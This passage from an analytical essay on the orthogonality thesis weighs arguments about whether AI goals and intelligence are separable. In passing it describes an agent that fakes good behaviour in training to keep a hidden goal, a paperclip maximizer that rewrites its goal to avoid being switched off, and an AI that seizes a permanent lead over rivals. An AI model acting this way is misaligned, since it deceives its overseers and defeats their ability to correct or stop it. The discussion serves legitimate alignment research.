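This supports Taylor only in part, because Millidge's argument is about what he calls orthogonality at runtime, where an agent can switch goals while operating. It is not about orthogonality in design, where engineers can build an agent for any goal. A litter policy trained from scratch might be as good at its job as the delivery policy was, in which case the learning method would be orthogonal in design even though neither policy could switch goals. Millidge's point about efficiency makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that agents would perform worse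 at some goals even after fresh training, because a method that exploits the structure of some problems will probably suit some goals more than others.

### Whether capable agents become more separable

Storing answers saves work only if the same tasks recur. An agent that faces many different tasks has more use for general planning, so the agents in Taylor's examples may be less separable than more capable ones will be. Another of Millidge's readers suggested in 2023 that a network trained on a broad range of data can pursue any goal a person might plausibly have. He expected some, but not all, of this flexibility to survive reinforcement learning. The team of agents that later killed Minecraft's dragon fits this description, since its goal came from a paragraph of instructions, but goals that no human has ever had would be a harder test.

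#### Diverse training and a single fixed goal

Ruthenis argues in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* that varied training pushes agents towards one explicit goal. A wrapper-mind is an agent in which everything serves a single fixed goal. Let R be the standard by which training corrects the agent. In a narrow environment, habits are enough. A pocket calculator, for example, needs no goal. But if training covers many complex environments, including new ones, any fixed set of habits will eventually lead the agent away from R. For example, a game player that seeks tools will do badly in a world full of useless tools. Ruthenis concludes that only an agent aiming at R itself would do well everywhere. Training would also remove competing goals, because resources are sometimes so scarce that any distraction leads to failure.

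He doesn't claim that real training will reach this end point, or that it will give agents the goal their designers intended. He expects a messy process that might stop halfway, as he thinks it did with humans.

A commenter replied that Ruthenis had conflated how an agent organises its motives with what those motives are for. A clever agent with some other fixed goal could work out what training rewards and behave accordingly, so that training wouldn't change its goal. Selection for good behaviour can't distinguish this agent from one that wants R. The commenter also thought the argument was close to circular. If Ruthenis can explain away every agent that doesn't want R by saying that its training wasn't diverse enough, he has claimed only that enough selection for R-seekers produces R-seekers.

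Ruthenis answered with a version that avoids some of this difficulty. If the environment is too varied for the agent's memory to hold all the habits it needs, the agent must be able to invent new ones, and training would direct that ability towards R. The commenter agreed that a competent agent needs this ability, but thought that an agent with a collection of ordinary motives could use it when necessary. People plan for whatever they currently care about, and evolution never restricted their planning to inclusive fitness.

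The two disagree about what capable agents will want, but both expect such agents to have a general ability to work out new behaviour, which they say could serve different goals. If they are right, the goals and abilities of capable agents will be more separable than those of a model-free learner that plays Minecraft. Neither offers experimental evidence.

#### Goals and beliefs that evolve together

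Another LessWrong writer expects selection to link an agent's goals to its beliefs. An agent can want only what its picture of the world can represent. A worm with 302 neurons can try to avoid heat, but it can't want a job because it can't represent one. Higher intelligence doesn't remove this limit entirely, because an agent is always smaller than its world and some concepts will be too large for it. The writer suggests that selection gives organisms a picture of the world suited to representing goals that help them reproduce. This makes him hopeful about AI, because he expects training to produce only goals and beliefs that fit this kind of selection.

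Bostrom already excluded minds too simple to hold a goal, so the worm is not a new problem for the thesis. The claim about selection is more interesting, but it concerns only which combinations of goals and beliefs arise. Even if certain goals and beliefs always appear together in surviving animals, the same brain with a different goal might have been just as intelligent.

Selection may also allow a wide range of goals. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* starts from a similar principle, that we should expect AIs to have motives that training selects because of the behaviour they produce. But it notes that very different motives meet this condition. An AI might behave very well in training with either a mixture of context-specific habits or an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

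#### Changing a goal in order to bargain

An agent with a separate, replaceable goal might have reasons to replace it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, imagine a paperclip maximizer whose programmers fear it and may switch it off. Like Parfit's stranded man, it can't make a believable promise, so it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. If the programmers can see that the change is real, they may leave it running, and it will make more paperclips than if they switched it off.

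This seems paradoxical, because nobody should be better at choosing plans for making paperclips than an agent that wants only paperclips. Miller and colleagues answer that the best plan can include changing the agent's utility function, if the agent expects the change to serve its present goal better. That will usually be true only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe what it wants.

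In one example of a negotiation, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly can't bear to receive less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. If both were like this, they would get nothing. A more intelligent agent should be better at recognising when changing its own goal in this way would benefit it, so its eventual goal depends partly on its intelligence.

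Miller and colleagues present this as a violation of the "strong" orthogonality thesis, but they use "strong" differently from Yudkowsky. Their strong thesis is that almost any level of intelligence and almost any goal can go together in every environment. They accept the weaker claim that each such pair is possible in some environment, such as one where the agent is so powerful that it can ignore everyone else.

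In the most extreme case that Miller and colleagues consider, many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, any small disadvantage is fatal, and they can't agree to limit the competition. Each AI devotes a share p of its utility function to influencing the others, for example by really wanting to keep its promises, and the rest to its original goal. If a higher p brings more resources, an AI with p = 0.50 loses to one with p = 0.51, and p rises towards 1. The survivors might end up with nearly identical goals. Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. For example, if aggressive agents exploit passive ones but ruin each other, the population could settle into a mixture of both.

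An agent makes these changes to its goal because they serve the goal it already has. A paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer with the same design would have similar reasons to compromise and would probably give up similar amounts. So the argument casts more doubt on whether agents keep their goals than on whether designers can freely choose those goals at the start. An agent could also protect its original goal by adding a rule against any later change that would be worse by that goal's standard, although this might make new partners trust the agent less.

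### From two cases to almost all architectures

Taylor's claim that orthogonality holds for "almost no architectures" isn't precise until we say how large a difference in intelligence between agents with different goals counts, and how to weigh one architecture against another. If orthogonality required exactly equal intelligence for every goal, her claim would be nearly trivial, because two scores measured to enough decimal places hardly ever match.

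A reasonable definition therefore needs a tolerance ε. An architecture is orthogonal within ε, for some class of goals and range of environments, if

lowest score ≥ (1 − ε) × highest score.

Scores of 96 and 100 satisfy this for a tolerance of 5%, while scores of 60 and 100 need a tolerance of at least 40%. In the comments on Yudkowsky's page, he and Paul Christiano found they had assumed different tolerances. Yudkowsky counted the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources, and have about equally advanced technology. Christiano had assumed that the gap must shrink towards zero as agents become more sophisticated. He would call the thesis very likely if it required only 50% efficiency, but he thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was much too high even then.

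Whether a small difference matters depends on how long agents compete. Suppose one agent's resources grow by 10% a year and another's by 9.5%. If they start equal, the faster-growing one has about 1.6 times as much after a century, but about 95 times as much after a thousand years. A gap this small might not stop a paperclip maximizer from taking over the world, but it could determine which goals are common after a very long competition.

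Unequal scores also don't guarantee that an architecture has the "especially smart values" Taylor expects almost everywhere. If 99 goals score 10 and one scores 2, the architecture isn't orthogonal, but no goal stands out as especially intelligent. If the last goal scores 30 instead, that goal does. To support her claim, Taylor would need evidence that the second pattern is common.

The choice of weights could reverse the result. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight, and we could likewise give simple architectures more weight. A program that tries every plan and scores the results with whatever utility function it is given is short, so orthogonal architectures might have a large share of the weight. If we instead weight architectures by what they can achieve with a realistic amount of computation, slow planners count for little and Taylor's claim becomes more plausible. She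 refers to "empirically realized agent architectures", which suggests counting the ones that exist. But then the claim is partly about current engineering, and new designs could make it false.

Her two cases are also rather similar, since reinforcement learning and evolution both find good designs by trial and error. They provide little evidence about agents that start with a good model of the world. The experiments with simulated birds extend her claim to some planners, but only to those with limited foresight, memory or models. So the evidence supports a narrower version of step 4, that architectures often have especially intelligent goals when their limitations matter for the tasks they face.

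### What follows for arguments about AI risk

Yudkowsky says the thesis matters because it supports two claims: people could build a nice AI, and if they try and fail, the AI won't decide to be nice anyway. The warning in the second claim depends on the existence form of the thesis and the assumption that methods within human reach can produce both safe and dangerous AIs. It doesn't depend on an orthogonal architecture, because an architecture that favours some goals over others could still produce a capable agent with a terrible goal.

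The hopeful claim needs a stronger condition, which Yudkowsky's page calls value loadability. It requires at least one method that people could really use to build an advanced AI with any goal they chose. This is close to the steelman, but adds that people can build the architecture. So if orthogonal architectures are as rare as Taylor thinks, the people with most reason to worry are those who want to give an AI a particular benevolent goal. Christiano made the related point that human values seemed a much more likely exception to the thesis than paperclips.

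Forecasting what AIs will want requires much more than the existence form of the thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises the view that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motives, and that alignment is therefore extremely unlikely to succeed. Taylor's argument also counts against this view, because if training methods favour certain goals, we can't estimate the risk by treating all goals as equally likely.

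But a relationship between intelligence and goals could make AI more dangerous. One reader of Millidge's essay suggested that it would be easy to make a game-playing agent seek power and hard to make it enjoy banter, while the opposite would be true of a chat system. He expected alignment to become harder if companies moved from chat systems to agents trained with reinforcement learning to make long-term plans.

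The especially intelligent goals that Taylor describes, such as building varied and interesting things, don't include kindness either. A curious agent might study people without caring what happened to them, and an agent that liked acquiring resources would compete with people for those resources. Even *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that the long-run success of goals favouring intelligence would not guarantee compatibility with humans.

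The same essay concedes that an AI with a dull goal may need to win only once, because with a large enough lead over its rivals it could prevent any further competition. The essay replies that staying in control forever would take a great deal of intelligence, since the AI would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict. But a paperclip maximizer could recognise this too, and improve its intelligence to protect its paperclips.

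### Human morality and the need for alignment

Promise-keeping illustrates Taylor's suggestion that morality is a convenient proxy for fitness. Someone who keeps promises because it is right doesn't have to estimate, each time, the chance of getting caught breaking one. If people often misjudged that chance, selection might favour the moral motive, much as it favoured a taste for food in animals that misjudged their prospects. Taylor offers this as an approach to studying morality, not a finding. If she is right, an AI with different limitations might have no use for that proxy.

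She made this suggestion under the post *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, which speculates that an AI with thousands of competing goals would be safer because it would struggle to decide on anything radical. In the post's deliberately simple model, each added goal doubles the work of finding the best plan. An AI with 1,000 goals would need about 10^301 operations, while all the computers on Earth perform about 10^28 a year. But an AI that couldn't find the best plan might act on a rough one instead. The post also acknowledges that too many goals might make an AI incoherent and more dangerous.

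Taylor doesn't think that obliqueness would make superintelligent AI morally good. The computer scientist Wei Dai, replying to her 2024 essay, argued that alignment is as important as ever under obliqueness, because mature superintelligences could still end up with different values, only some of which match ours, or what ours should be. Dai added that Yudkowsky had recognised similar complications early on with coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Dai thought Taylor's position was in practice much closer to Yudkowsky's than to Land's, which implies that people should simply make AI more capable.

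He also asked whether Taylor meant something more troubling, that people's present values are their real ones and perhaps no superintelligence could share them. People would then have to choose between alignment and superintelligence. Taylor comes close to this when she writes that nobody can greatly influence the far future without accepting some of the changes in values that come with higher intelligence. She compares this to steering a boat in a current, where a good course accounts for the current but the person steering still has some choice of destination.
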